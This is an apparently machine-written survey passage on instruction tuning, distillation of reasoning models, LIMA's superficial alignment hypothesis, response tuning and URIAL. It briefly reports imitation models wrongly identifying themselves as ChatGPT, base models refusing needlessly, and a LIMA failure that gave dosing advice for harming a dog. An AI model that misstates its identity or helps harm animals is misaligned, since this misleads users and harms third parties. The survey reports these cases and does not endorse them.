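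Teaching a model to decline can reduce the number of questions it answers correctly. When Gekhman and colleagues changed the training answers for unknown facts to "I don't know", the model answered only 58.7% of the questions. Its accuracy on those was 61.8%, up from 43.0% on all the questions before the change, but its share of correct answers across all the questions fell to about 36%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

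### Replies to the 2023 conclusion

Other imitation data gave better results than ShareGPT-Mix. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's instructions raised LLaMA 13B's programming and MMLU scores, and ShareGPT data also raised several scores. The finding that broad imitation doesn't improve any benchmark score therefore depends partly on the training set-up and the tests.

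A stronger reply came from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that learnt to solve problems through reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers. Before answering, it writes hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning, in which it tries approaches and checks its steps. DeepSeek then trained smaller models on R1's output, a process called *distillation*. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the data consisted of about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, and the smaller models were versions of Qwen and Llama with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

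The students outperformed the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that the two largest also beat OpenAI's o1-mini, a commercial reasoning model, on programming and mathematics. These tests check the final answer, so a confident tone does not raise the score. DeepSeek also tried the reinforcement learning directly on a smaller model, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the distilled models, which learned by imitating a stronger model, did better.

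The content of the responses may be part of the explanation. ShareGPT answers mostly give ChatGPT's conclusions, which a weaker model can repeat without being able to reach them. R1's responses also include the reasoning steps, each of which may be easy enough for the weaker model to learn and reuse on new problems. Style and ability are harder to separate here, because a writing habit such as checking a result before giving it also makes the result more likely to be right.

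DeepSeek's training also differed from the ShareGPT-Mix experiments because DeepSeek filtered the examples for quality, used much better base models than LLaMA as students, and trained them on far more text. If the reasoning examples averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total 1.2 billion, eight times the largest amount Gudibande and colleagues used. Nobody has separated the effects of these factors here, though later successes with much smaller reasoning datasets suggest that quantity isn't the main one.

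These results conflict more with the title of the 2023 study than with its details. Gudibande and colleagues found that narrow imitation worked, and they expected broad imitation to need far more data of higher quality, or a stronger base model. DeepSeek had all of these and concentrated on reasoning. The study's general advice to improve base models instead of imitating better models no longer holds, because DeepSeek's student models benefited from both.

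The conclusion still holds when a weak base model is trained on a modest set of finished chat answers. Such a model learns the form of the answers far more readily than the ability needed to produce them. DeepSeek saw something similar while developing R1. An early version trained on a few thousand conversational examples scored 50.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 24.7% for a version trained by reinforcement learning alone. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the early version scored 59.0% and the other scored 77.9%.

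The 2023 result has held up best for factual knowledge. Becker and colleagues compared Qwen3 4B trained on Open Assistant with the same model trained on the much larger and more varied Tülu 3 mixture. The larger dataset raised the programming score from 83.8% to 89.3% and the score for following precise instructions from 57.5% to 71.7%, but the share of supported claims in biographies fell from 36.0% to 34.4%.

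### Refusals, toxicity and mistaken identity

Models trained to imitate ChatGPT's style also picked up some of OpenAI's decisions about what it should say. Gudibande and colleagues tested their imitation models on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that can lead a model into abusive text. The imitation models' continuations were much less toxic than the base model's, and toxicity fell further with more training data. Gudibande and colleagues attribute this to the models learning to decline as ChatGPT does.

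A developer could therefore get some of the effect of OpenAI's safety training without paying people to write examples. It is unclear how much of this effect came from ChatGPT's refusals, because the experiment did not test polite answers from another source. Almost any assistant training might make a model less likely to continue an abusive opening. LMSYS still warned that Vicuna had not been trained enough to guarantee safety, and it filtered what people typed into its public demo.

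Much less is known about what distilled reasoning models inherit in this respect. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* leaves the effect of distillation on a model's values and personality to future research.

A model trained on ChatGPT conversations can introduce itself as ChatGPT, in ChatGPT's own wording. When a user asks ChatGPT what it is, a correct answer gives its name and says that OpenAI made it. In a training set, that answer becomes a target, even though it is false when a different model writes it. LMSYS listed "accurately identifying itself" among the things Vicuna might fail to do.

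This mistake doesn't prove that a developer deliberately trained on ChatGPT's output. DeepSeek says it pretrained the base model behind R1 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't check this claim. But by then people had posted so much of ChatGPT's writing online that a base model could learn its name and some of its style before any instruction tuning began.

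## LIMA and its 1,000 curated examples

Alpaca and the ShareGPT datasets contain tens of thousands of answers written by OpenAI's models. In *LIMA* (May 2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues, a group based mainly at Meta, tried a far smaller set of answers written by people. They trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on exactly 1,000 examples, with no preference training, and compared the result with the leading commercial assistants. The name stands for "Less Is More for Alignment" and refers to both the dataset and the model.

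### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues built the dataset to test what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, while alignment (their word for instruction tuning and preference training) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already produce helpful answers among many other formats, and tuning only has to teach it which format to use, so a fairly small set of examples should be enough.

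The hypothesis does not define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) tried to fill this gap with algorithmic information theory. Much of the later disagreement about the hypothesis depends on how strictly one reads these words.

### Where the examples came from

Zhou and colleagues wanted prompts that varied as much as possible and answers that all sounded like the same helpful assistant. They took 750 examples from websites and wrote or edited the other 250.

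| Source | Examples | Average prompt (tokens) | Average answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 117 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 119 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 |
| Reddit writing prompts | 150 | 34 | 274 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 40 | 334 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions, edited | 50 | 236 | 92 |

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer forums. The researchers spread their sample across its communities, took the highest-scoring questions and kept the top answer to each only if it had a score of at least 10. They then filtered for style, keeping only answers that were between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long, did not use the first person ("I" or "my") and did not refer to other answers on the page. They removed links and images but left lists and blocks of code.

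For examples from wikiHow, a site of how-to guides, the researchers used the article's title as the prompt and its text as the answer. A script changed the usual opening, "This article", to "The following answer". Popular Reddit answers are often jokes, so the researchers picked 150 stories and poems by hand.

The LIMA researchers wrote 200 of the answers themselves, in a uniform tone. Many begin by acknowledging the question, which had improved the model in early experiments. For example, the answer to a request for a book club invitation begins by introducing an example email. The last 50 examples are academic tasks such as summarising and paraphrasing, lightly edited to match that tone.

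The resulting style is only partly uniform. When Li and colleagues later had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer some of the same prompts, its answers were much more alike than LIMA's. But LIMA's answers are consistently long, averaging about 685 tokens, roughly ten times as many as Alpaca's. LIMA therefore has about a fifth as many answer tokens as Alpaca, although it has only one example for every 52 in Alpaca. The 200 wikiHow articles supply more than half of LIMA's answer tokens.

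### The comparison with commercial assistants

Training went through the data up to 15 times. Zhou and colleagues chose the final version by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes, or about 160 to 310 updates. They couldn't rely on worsening perplexity on held-out answers, the usual sign of too much training, because the model's own answers got better as perplexity got worse.

They then wrote or collected 300 new prompts and had crowd workers compare LIMA's answer to each one with another model's.

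| Compared with | LIMA's answer preferred or about equal |
|---|---|
| Text-davinci-003 | 65% |
| Bard | 58% |
| Claude | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

The 43% includes ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4 outright on 57% of prompts. LIMA's result is still strong for a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. The researchers also graded 50 sampled answers individually, and judged 25 excellent, 19 acceptable and 6 failures. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training data, 20% of answers failed, against 12% in the main sample, but these samples are too small to show whether the rates really differ.

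The test may have slightly favoured LIMA. One group of researchers wrote training prompts and another wrote 230 of the test prompts, but the two groups had been in close contact and said they shared some assumptions. The test also didn't check facts separately, and Ghosh and colleagues later found that a smaller model trained on LIMA's long answers often filled out its own answers with invented details.

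Zhou and colleagues also trained the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. Crowd workers preferred LIMA's answers more often than they preferred the Alpaca-trained model's. Both models had the same base, so the data must explain the difference, but the datasets differ in length, authorship and accuracy as well as in how carefully they were curated. Careful curation may not even be necessary. When Zhao and colleagues tested a smaller model, training on the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers worked better than training on LIMA's examples.

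### Variety, quality and quantity

To find out what mattered in the training data, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on other datasets and had ChatGPT rate the helpfulness of the answers from 1 to 6.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether varied prompts help by comparing a model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples with one trained on 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. The Stack Exchange model scored significantly higher. But the two sites differ in other ways, as the researchers acknowledge, and wikiHow's answers are more than three times as long, so the result is only weak evidence that varied prompts help.

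The test of quality is better controlled because all the data came from Stack Exchange. A model trained on filtered answers scored 0.5 points higher than one trained on unfiltered answers. The filters acted on length and voice as well as readers' votes, so any of these could explain the difference. The rating scale's description of a 6 also includes headings, bullet points or numbered lists, so an excellent answer without them could lose a point.

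Finally, they increased the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples by up to 16 times, and the score did not rise. This is the most striking of the three results and resembles the FLAN finding that more templates for the same tasks hardly helped. But all the extra examples were of one kind, and ChatGPT was rating helpfulness, so a model that had become better at algebra might have received the same score.

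### Thirty conversations and thirteen refusals

Each of the 1,000 examples consists of one request and one answer. LIMA could still hold a conversation to some extent, but it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges in 6 of 10 test chats. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 conversations, 10 of their own and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and retrained the model from the start.

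| Training data | Failed turns | Excellent turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 single exchanges | 15 of 42 | 45.2% |
| The same, plus 30 conversations | 1 of 46 | 76.1% |

Thirty examples can't teach a model what conversation is, so the result supports the idea that LLaMA had already learnt it from pretraining. It also shows how much a small part of a dataset can change a default. In another experiment, LIMA often failed to follow a requested structure until the researchers added six examples with set sections, such as a product page. It could then write a marketing plan under the five headings a user had asked for, although the training data contained no marketing plans. The researchers published only a couple of before-and-after samples, so it's unclear how reliable the improvement was.

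Refusals were harder to teach. The training data included 13 harmful or offensive requests, each with an answer that declined some or all of it and explained why. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, for example, but often missed harmful intent that was only implied. No version was trained without the 13 examples for comparison, so their contribution is unknown.

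One of the failures also shows that the thousand examples made the assistant's voice likely but did not eliminate other voices. A user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's noisy dog. LIMA replied as if from personal experience, beginning "I have used", then named a drug and gave dosing guidelines. The researchers had removed first-person answers from their Stack Exchange data, so this voice probably came from forum posts in LLaMA's pretraining text. LIMA used the assistant's voice in another sample, where a user asked how to break up a colleague's relationship and it began by calling this unethical.

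### Tasks with right answers

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that the evidence came almost entirely from chat, where judges compare answers by preference. They trained base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples for tasks that a program can mark, including school mathematics, programming and questions that take several steps. Accuracy kept rising, roughly according to a power law:

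P ∝ D^(1/b)

P is accuracy, D is the number of training examples, and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 10^(1/4), or about 1.8. The law can only hold over a limited range, since accuracy can't pass 100%, but accuracy showed no sign of the early plateau seen in LIMA's quantity test.

They also trained Llama 3 8B on LIMA and, separately, on 1,000 examples of the task being tested. GPT-4o then compared the two models' answers, using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper.

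| Test | Training data | Correct answers | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | LIMA | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| | 1,000 GSM8K examples | 46.5% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions (SubQA) | LIMA | 21% | 20% |
| | 1,000 SubQA examples | 36% | 57% |

On mathematics, the judge, GPT-4o, overwhelmingly preferred the LIMA model, which was wrong 85% of the time. If accuracy and preference were measured on the same answers, the percentages imply that GPT-4o chose a wrong answer from the LIMA model over a right one from its rival on at least 16% of the problems. The rival's training answers consist of terse sub-questions, a marker and a number, which look much less like an assistant's explanation. GPT-4o did not make this mistake on SubQA, so it doesn't always favour a chat style.

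Some of the accuracy gap may come from format, because the task-trained model had practised the test's layout. To check how much format could explain the gains, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Most of the improvement in format came with the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as they added thousands more.

That division supports only part of the hypothesis. A model does learn a response style from very few examples, as Zhou and colleagues had said, but the claim that little remains to be learnt afterwards is wrong for these tasks. A defender could reply that more examples make the model better at using abilities it already has, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this. But the hypothesis would be hard to test if every improvement counted as the use of an old ability.

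Raghavendra and colleagues, who call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification", also questioned the claim that knowledge comes only from pretraining. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended and fine-tuned the model on them. It answered 65% of direct questions about the events correctly, or 81% if it had first been trained to reason in steps. On questions that required combining an event with another fact, the figures were 37% and 55%. Fine-tuning can therefore add facts, though the models still invented details about many of the events.

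### s1 and LIMO: long reasoning as a default

Early in 2025, two groups applied LIMA's approach to mathematics. They wanted a model that would reason at length by default, as DeepSeek-R1 and the models distilled from it do, but they used 1,000 examples or fewer instead of DeepSeek's 800,000.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with 59,029 questions, mostly from mathematics and science competitions, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning for each one. They removed faulty examples and any question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already solve. From the 24,496 left, they repeatedly picked a subject at random, then a question within it, favouring questions with long reasoning. The final 1,000 examples cover about 50 subjects and average 4,700 tokens, around six times as long as LIMA's.

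They used these to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. A week later they released a second version, s1.1, which had the same questions but used reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1.

| Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | – | 84.0% |
| 1,000 from Gemini (s1) | 50.0% | 26.7% | 92.6% |
| 1,000 from DeepSeek-R1 (s1.1) | 56.7% | 50.0% | 94.4% |

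AIME has 30 problems a year, so each one is worth 3.3 points. Changing the teacher that wrote the answers raised the score by only two problems on AIME 2024, but by seven on AIME 2025. As with GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's instructions, the same questions produced a better model when a different teacher answered them.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) selected 817 problems from tens of millions, keeping those that even strong reasoning models often failed to solve. They collected correct solutions from people and models, including R1, and kept the ones with detailed steps and frequent checks. In their tests, training on these examples raised the same Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 from 16.5% to 57.1%. When they trained it instead on 100,000 ordinary competition solutions from the NuminaMath collection, its score fell to 6.5%. With 114,000 examples solved by R1, it reached 50.2%,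 only about two problems behind LIMO. The kind of solution seems to have mattered much more than the selection of problems.

To test this, they sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five levels of quality and trained a model on each. The model trained on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME than the one trained on the worst. It also wrote 5,290 tokens per answer, compared with 230 for the other model, and its most frequent keyword was "wait". The better solutions were also better organised and included checks of the work, so it's hard to say how much of the gain came from length alone.

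Training examples also teach a model when to stop reasoning. In one experiment, Muennighoff and colleagues cut examples off at 4,096 tokens, which removed the end of 74% of them, so the training data rarely showed the model moving from reasoning to an answer. On AIME, the resulting model wrote an average of 20,721 tokens of reasoning and scored 30.0%, while a model trained on complete examples wrote 6,984 and scored 50.0%. The researchers could also make the model reason for longer. When it was about to stop, their software blocked the token that ends the reasoning and inserted the word "Wait", and the model usually went on to check its work. Doing this up to four times raised the AIME 2024 score from 50.0% to 56.7%.

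### Why the starting model matters

LIMO worked less well on an older model. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which has the same design and size as the Qwen2.5 model, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH500, while the Qwen2.5 model scored 57.1% and 94.8%. The researchers attribute the difference to the larger amount of good mathematics and code in Qwen2.5's pretraining. The two models had also gone through different instruction tuning, so pretraining may not explain all of it.

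A calculation shows why long reasoning needs a capable model. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, treat a solution as a chain of steps and multiply their chances of success:

P(solution) = s_1 × s_2 × ... × s_n

Here s_i is the chance of getting step i right, and n is the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time solves a 20-step problem 82% of the time, since 0.99^20 ≈ 0.82. At 90% per step, it succeeds only 12% of the time. Checking can correct some mistakes, but only if the model can recognise them. A few hundred examples can teach a model to break a problem down and check each part, but they contain far too little algebra to make each part reliable.

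Muennighoff and colleagues draw the same lesson as the LIMA paper, suggesting that the ability to reason was already present from pretraining and that their 1,000 examples only activated it. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) offers some support, since the models that had seen reasoning data in pretraining gained most from later fine-tuning. But *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself.

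The s1 and LIMO results can't settle this question, because both groups started from a model that had already been instruction-tuned, and Qwen's pretraining text may also have included questions paired with answers. The model had already been trained on many examples before theirs, so 1,000 is a poor estimate of how many it takes to teach long reasoning from scratch.

### Later tests of "less is more"

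Sun and colleagues retested these models, running each AIME 2024 problem at least eight times, and grouped the problems by difficulty. They also trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on long R1 solutions that they did not curate further.

| Reasoning examples | Medium problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 1.0% |
| s1 (1,000) | 58.8% | 8.3% |
| s1.1 (1,000) | 91.3% | 31.3% |
| LIMO (817) | 87.5% | 28.1% |
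| 1,000 uncurated R1 solutions | 93.4% | 28.4% |
| 10,000 uncurated R1 solutions | 97.5% | 52.1% |
| About 1 million (OpenThinker2) | 97.5% | 64.6% |

The high scores of s1.1 and LIMO on medium problems are partly a result of how the problems were sorted, because a problem counted as medium if models like these solved it more than half the time. The uncurated set, which is better evidence, did as well as the curated ones, so a small number of long R1 solutions seems to be enough for medium problems, with or without curation. On hard problems, more data helped a great deal. Sun and colleagues also tried picking 1,000 examples to resemble the hard test problems, but this raised scores by only four or five points, less than doubling the number of uncurated examples did.

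This conflicts with the s1 experiments, in which a model trained on 1,000 random examples scored 36.7% on AIME 2024 and one trained on the selected examples scored 50.0%. That gap is four problems on a single run, and Sun and colleagues measured s1 itself at 35.8% over eight runs, so much of the gap could be chance. On the larger MATH500 test, the two models were only 2.4 points apart.

Small datasets also benefit from repetition, an effect that comparisons of dataset size can hide. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned true base models, keeping the number of updates the same. Olmo 3 7B scored 12 to 26 points higher after 128 passes through 400 long examples than after one pass through 51,200. Much of the difference came from learning to finish answers, since an unfinished answer gets no marks however good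 its reasoning is. Models reached the end of an answer 24% of the time after a single pass and close to 89% of the time after 32 passes.

Models trained on LIMA, s1 and LIMO saw each example between 5 and 15 times, so repetition may explain some of the gains credited to having a few good examples. It doesn't fully explain the s1 result, because training on all 59,000 examples scored about the same and used about 56 times as much computing time, which suggests a similar number of passes. Adding new examples can still help when the data is repeated. When Olmo 3 7B saw each example 16 times, going from 400 to 1,600 examples by a strong teacher raised its average score from 26.1% to 35.5%.

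Researchers still disagree about how to apply these results. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the structure and quality of reasoning data matter more than the amount, and that fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough to bring out a model's reasoning ability. Developers of general-purpose models still use more. The Olmo 3 team fine-tuned on more than two million examples, covering programming, instruction following and conversation as well as mathematics.

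"Quality" in this work doesn't necessarily mean that the answers are right. Muennighoff and colleagues graded only 53.6% of the s1 solutions as correct, and they kept the wrong ones to capture the process of reasoning. Kopiczko and colleagues trained one model only on solutions with wrong final answers and another only on solutions with right ones. After 16 passes through the examples, the model trained on wrong answers scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, against 37.3% for the other, and the two were about level on AIME 2025. The wrong solutions may come from harder problems, which could make up for their mistakes. Even so, this result would be hard to get if the models were mainly learning mathematical facts from the examples.

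## Instruction following without instruction data

The LIMA paper proposed that pretraining supplies nearly everything an assistant needs. If so, a developer should be able to leave out large parts of the tuning data and still get an assistant. Researchers have tested this by leaving out the instructions, then the variety of tasks, and finally the fine-tuning itself.

### Training on responses alone

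*Response tuning* is instruction tuning with the instructions left blank. The model is given only the marker for the assistant's turn and the answer that follows. This can teach it what answers look like, but not which answer belongs to which request. Hewitt and colleagues first tried it in another project, as an extreme case of poor instructions. Hewitt expected the model to write nonsense.

Hewitt and colleagues tuned two base models on only the responses from LIMA's 1,030 examples, and the tuned models answered requests. They compared these models with versions tuned on the full instruction-response pairs, using a language model as the judge and correcting for length. Response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons, while the untuned model won 2.4%. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%.

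Two checks ruled out simple explanations. The words "user" and "assistant" in the markers might have helped the model work out what to do, but with the labels A and B, response-tuned Llama-2-7B still won 41.8% of the time. Some responses also begin by restating the question, which could let a model learn part of the connection between instructions and responses. After GPT-4 identified 99 such responses in LIMA and rewrote them without the restatement, OLMo-7B's win rate was 43.3%, almost the same as before.

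The likely explanation is that base models can already tell a matching response from a mismatched one, as the same researchers' ranking test showed. Suppose, in an invented example, that a base model given a question has a 90% chance of writing another question, an 8% chance of writing a matching answer and a 2% chance of writing a mismatched one. Response tuning can't favour the matching answer, so suppose it makes both kinds of answer 50 times as likely relative to another question. The weights become 0.9, 4 and 1, and dividing by their total gives about 15%, 68% and 17%. The matching answer is still four times as likely as the mismatched one, but it is now the most likely output.

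### What the instructions add

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested response tuning on newer base models. They used responses from a cleaned version of Alpaca, from LIMA, and from Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by people. Human raters accepted 84% of the answers from response-tuned Gemma-2-2B and 90% of those from Gemma-2-9B.

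Models trained on full pairs were better at following exact requirements. On InFoBench, a test that breaks each instruction into separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of them after training on Alpaca pairs and 69% after training on the responses alone. In one case, the response-tuned model was asked for exam questions, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons, but it put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas. It also scored lower on school mathematics, at 43.6% compared with 51.0%, although the gap for Gemma-2-9B was less than two points.

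An and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn when to refuse without seeing any harmful requests. They trained models on 1,000 ordinary responses plus 100, 200 or 500 refusals, again without instructions. These models refused far more unsafe requests than models trained without refusals. With enough examples, they refused nearly as many as models trained on instruction-response pairs, and they refused harmless requests about as often.

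The wording of these refusals probably helped, because each one included the rule the request would break, which indicated roughly what the missing request was about. A bare "I can't help with that" contains no such clue, and the experiment doesn't show whether a model could learn from it.

### Training on one narrow task

Response tuning still uses varied, helpful answers. To test whether a model needs them, Hewitt and colleagues trained the same two base models on instruction–response pairs from only one of five tasks at a time: short Python programs, school mathematics problems, poems with a given title, recipes for a named dish, and chess games between players with given ratings. The table shows how often each model won against the same base model tuned on LIMA.

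| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| School mathematics | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

These win rates are well below those for response tuning, so training on good general answers does help. But a model finetuned only on poems could still explain in prose how US states got their names. Training on four of the five datasets made both models much less likely to just continue the prompt, as a base model does, without making them perform the trained task in response to every prompt.

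Some features of the narrow training style carried over. The mathematics examples end with four hash signs and the final number, and the model trained on them often added this ending to answers unrelated to mathematics. The recipe model began its answer about the states with a hyphen, as its training recipes did. Hewitt and colleagues used embeddings to compare requests with the mathematics problems and found that answers took on the full mathematical style only when the request resembled such a problem.

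Chess was the exception, because the model answered almost every request with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened because nearly all chess games begin in one of a few ways. If almost every training response starts with the same move, the model can learn to write that move after any instruction, and the most natural continuation is then the rest of the game. Poems and mathematics solutions start in many ways, so the model still has to use the request to choose its first words.

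A developer who tunes a model for one task therefore can't assume it will do only that task. Hewitt and colleagues recommend testing such a model as thoroughly as a general chatbot. Narrow data can also change a model's behaviour broadly, in ways its developer did not want.

### Three hand-written rules

Since such different datasets all produced some instruction following, Hewitt and colleagues suspected that the necessary change was simple. To test this, they wrote a small program that adjusts a base model's probabilities as it writes, with no training at all. The combined model gives each possible next token *w*, after the text *x*, the probability

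p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x).

Here p_base is the base model's probability, p_rules comes from the program, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program gives each token a score, and *e* raised to that score is the factor by which the token's probability changes relative to that of a token with a score of 0.

The first rule adds 15n/250 to the score of the end-of-turn token after n tokens. After 100 tokens the increase is 6, which multiplies the probability of stopping, relative to that of any unadjusted token, by about 400. This corrects the base model's tendency to write for too long.

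The second rule makes the same small set of changes at every step. It lowers the scores of 'I', 'We', 'should' and the symbols that make up the chat markers, because the base model used them to hedge, to refuse needlessly or to repeat the template. It slightly raises the scores of list markers, headings, new lines and the exclamation mark.

The third rule subtracts 1.5 from the score of every token that has already appeared, cutting its relative probability to about a fifth of what it was. Without this rule, the base model often wrote a sensible first sentence and then kept rewording it. In the published code, the penalty also applies to words in the instruction, which would discourage the model from repeating the question.

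With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons against its LIMA-tuned version, about the same as the best single-task model. Its win rate fell to 10.4% without the rule for stopping, 14.3% without the penalty for repetition and 16.3% without the fixed changes. The rules contain no information about recipes, states or how to answer a particular question, so the content of the answers must have come from the base model.

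The rules contain human knowledge of how an assistant should write, since the researchers adjusted them by hand on a separate set of 56 instructions. Hewitt doubts that fine-tuning learns the same rules. The experiment shows only that a simple change can make a base model answer, though not very well.

### URIAL: examples in the prompt

A prompt can also supply the missing style. Lin and colleagues developed URIAL, which leaves the base model's weights unchanged and puts the same 1,011 tokens of text before every request. The text contains general instructions for an assistant and three example exchanges. The example answers restate the question warmly, use numbered points where suitable, and end with a short summary. One declines to suggest ways of torturing a friend who stole money and offers constructive advice instead.

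URIAL's design follows from the finding that base and tuned models differ mainly in stylistic words, especially at the start of an answer. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could complete the answer fluently. URIAL's examples make the model likely to produce such an opening on its own.

GPT-4 rated the models' answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT rated their safety.

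| Model | Helpfulness | Accuracy | Safety | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, simple template | 3.05 | 3.14 | 1.57 | 162 |
| Llama-2-7B, plain examples | 3.32 | 3.56 | 1.97 | 87 |
| Llama-2-7B, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.29 | 200 |
| Vicuna 7B, tuned from Llama-2-7B | 4.43 | 4.33 | 4.60 | 185 |
| Mistral 7B, URIAL | 4.57 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 186 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 4.36 | 4.29 | 4.75 | 155 |

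Plain examples, with brief answers in a basic style, helped much less than URIAL did. But URIAL also added the general instructions, so the improvement can't be credited to the style of the examples alone. The higher accuracy ratings also need some caution, because URIAL gave Llama-2-7B no new facts. The ratings must have risen because the model produced better content, because better presentation influenced the judge, or both.

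Mistral 7B with URIAL received higher ratings than the official instruction-tuned version. In one example, Mistral with URIAL correctly answered that Facebook had changed its company name, while the tuned version answered that it had not. This shows that a good prompt can work better than weak tuning, but not that tuning is unnecessary. Lin and colleagues found that the open models they tested, including those with URIAL, were weak at programming and mathematics, and they expect such tasks to need training.

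An and colleagues combined this method with their own by removing the instructions from URIAL's examples, so the prompt showed the base model only a few sample answers. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B received similar ratings with and without the instructions.

### Measuring the change in bits

These experiments each measure the size of the change differently, by the number of examples, rules or words in a prompt. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, puts them on one scale by asking how long a computer program must be to make a given model perform a task well. They define *task complexity* as

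C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }.

T is a task with a way of scoring answers, such as solving school mathematics problems, and δ (delta) is the score to reach. θ (theta) stands for the model's weights, which the program P can use freely, and len(P) is the program's length in bits. C is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score using the model. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that many tasks need only a short program with the model but would need a very long one without it.

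No method can compute the length of the shortest program in general, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds of program. One stores a prompt, another stores training examples and fine-tunes the model on them when it runs, and the third stores a set of extra weights. They assumed that a program could use the model to compress its stored text. A token that the model gives a probability of 1/2 then takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three, so text that the model predicts well adds little to the program's length.

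A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the base version of Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on the GSM8K mathematics test. Without a program, none of the three base models in the study scored above 29.6%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised Olmo's score to 78.4%, and much longer programs improved it little further. For precise instruction following, the best results required programs slightly larger than 1.25 megabytes.

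Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models at different stages of training. With random weights, Olmo 3 7B scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K, whatever program they tried. After pretraining, it could reach 67.6%, but only with a program of about 625 kilobytes. After post-training, making the program longer than about 1.25 kilobytes had almost no effect on the score. On this account, post-training greatly shortens the program needed to get a high score that pretraining has already made possible.

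Post-training also raised the highest score, so it did more than shorten the program. For the smaller model SmolLM3, the best GSM8K score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. Some of this gain may have occurred because the developers of both models included training data for these tests in post-training.

The measure answers one of the objections to the LIMA paper. Raghavendra and colleagues had shown that scores keep rising with thousands of examples, which seemed to contradict the hypothesis. The new definition includes a score, so it allows for a model that needs very little information to reach 70% and far more to reach 90%. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues chose not to specify how short a program must be to count as superficial in their new version of the hypothesis.

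### Instruction data inside pretraining

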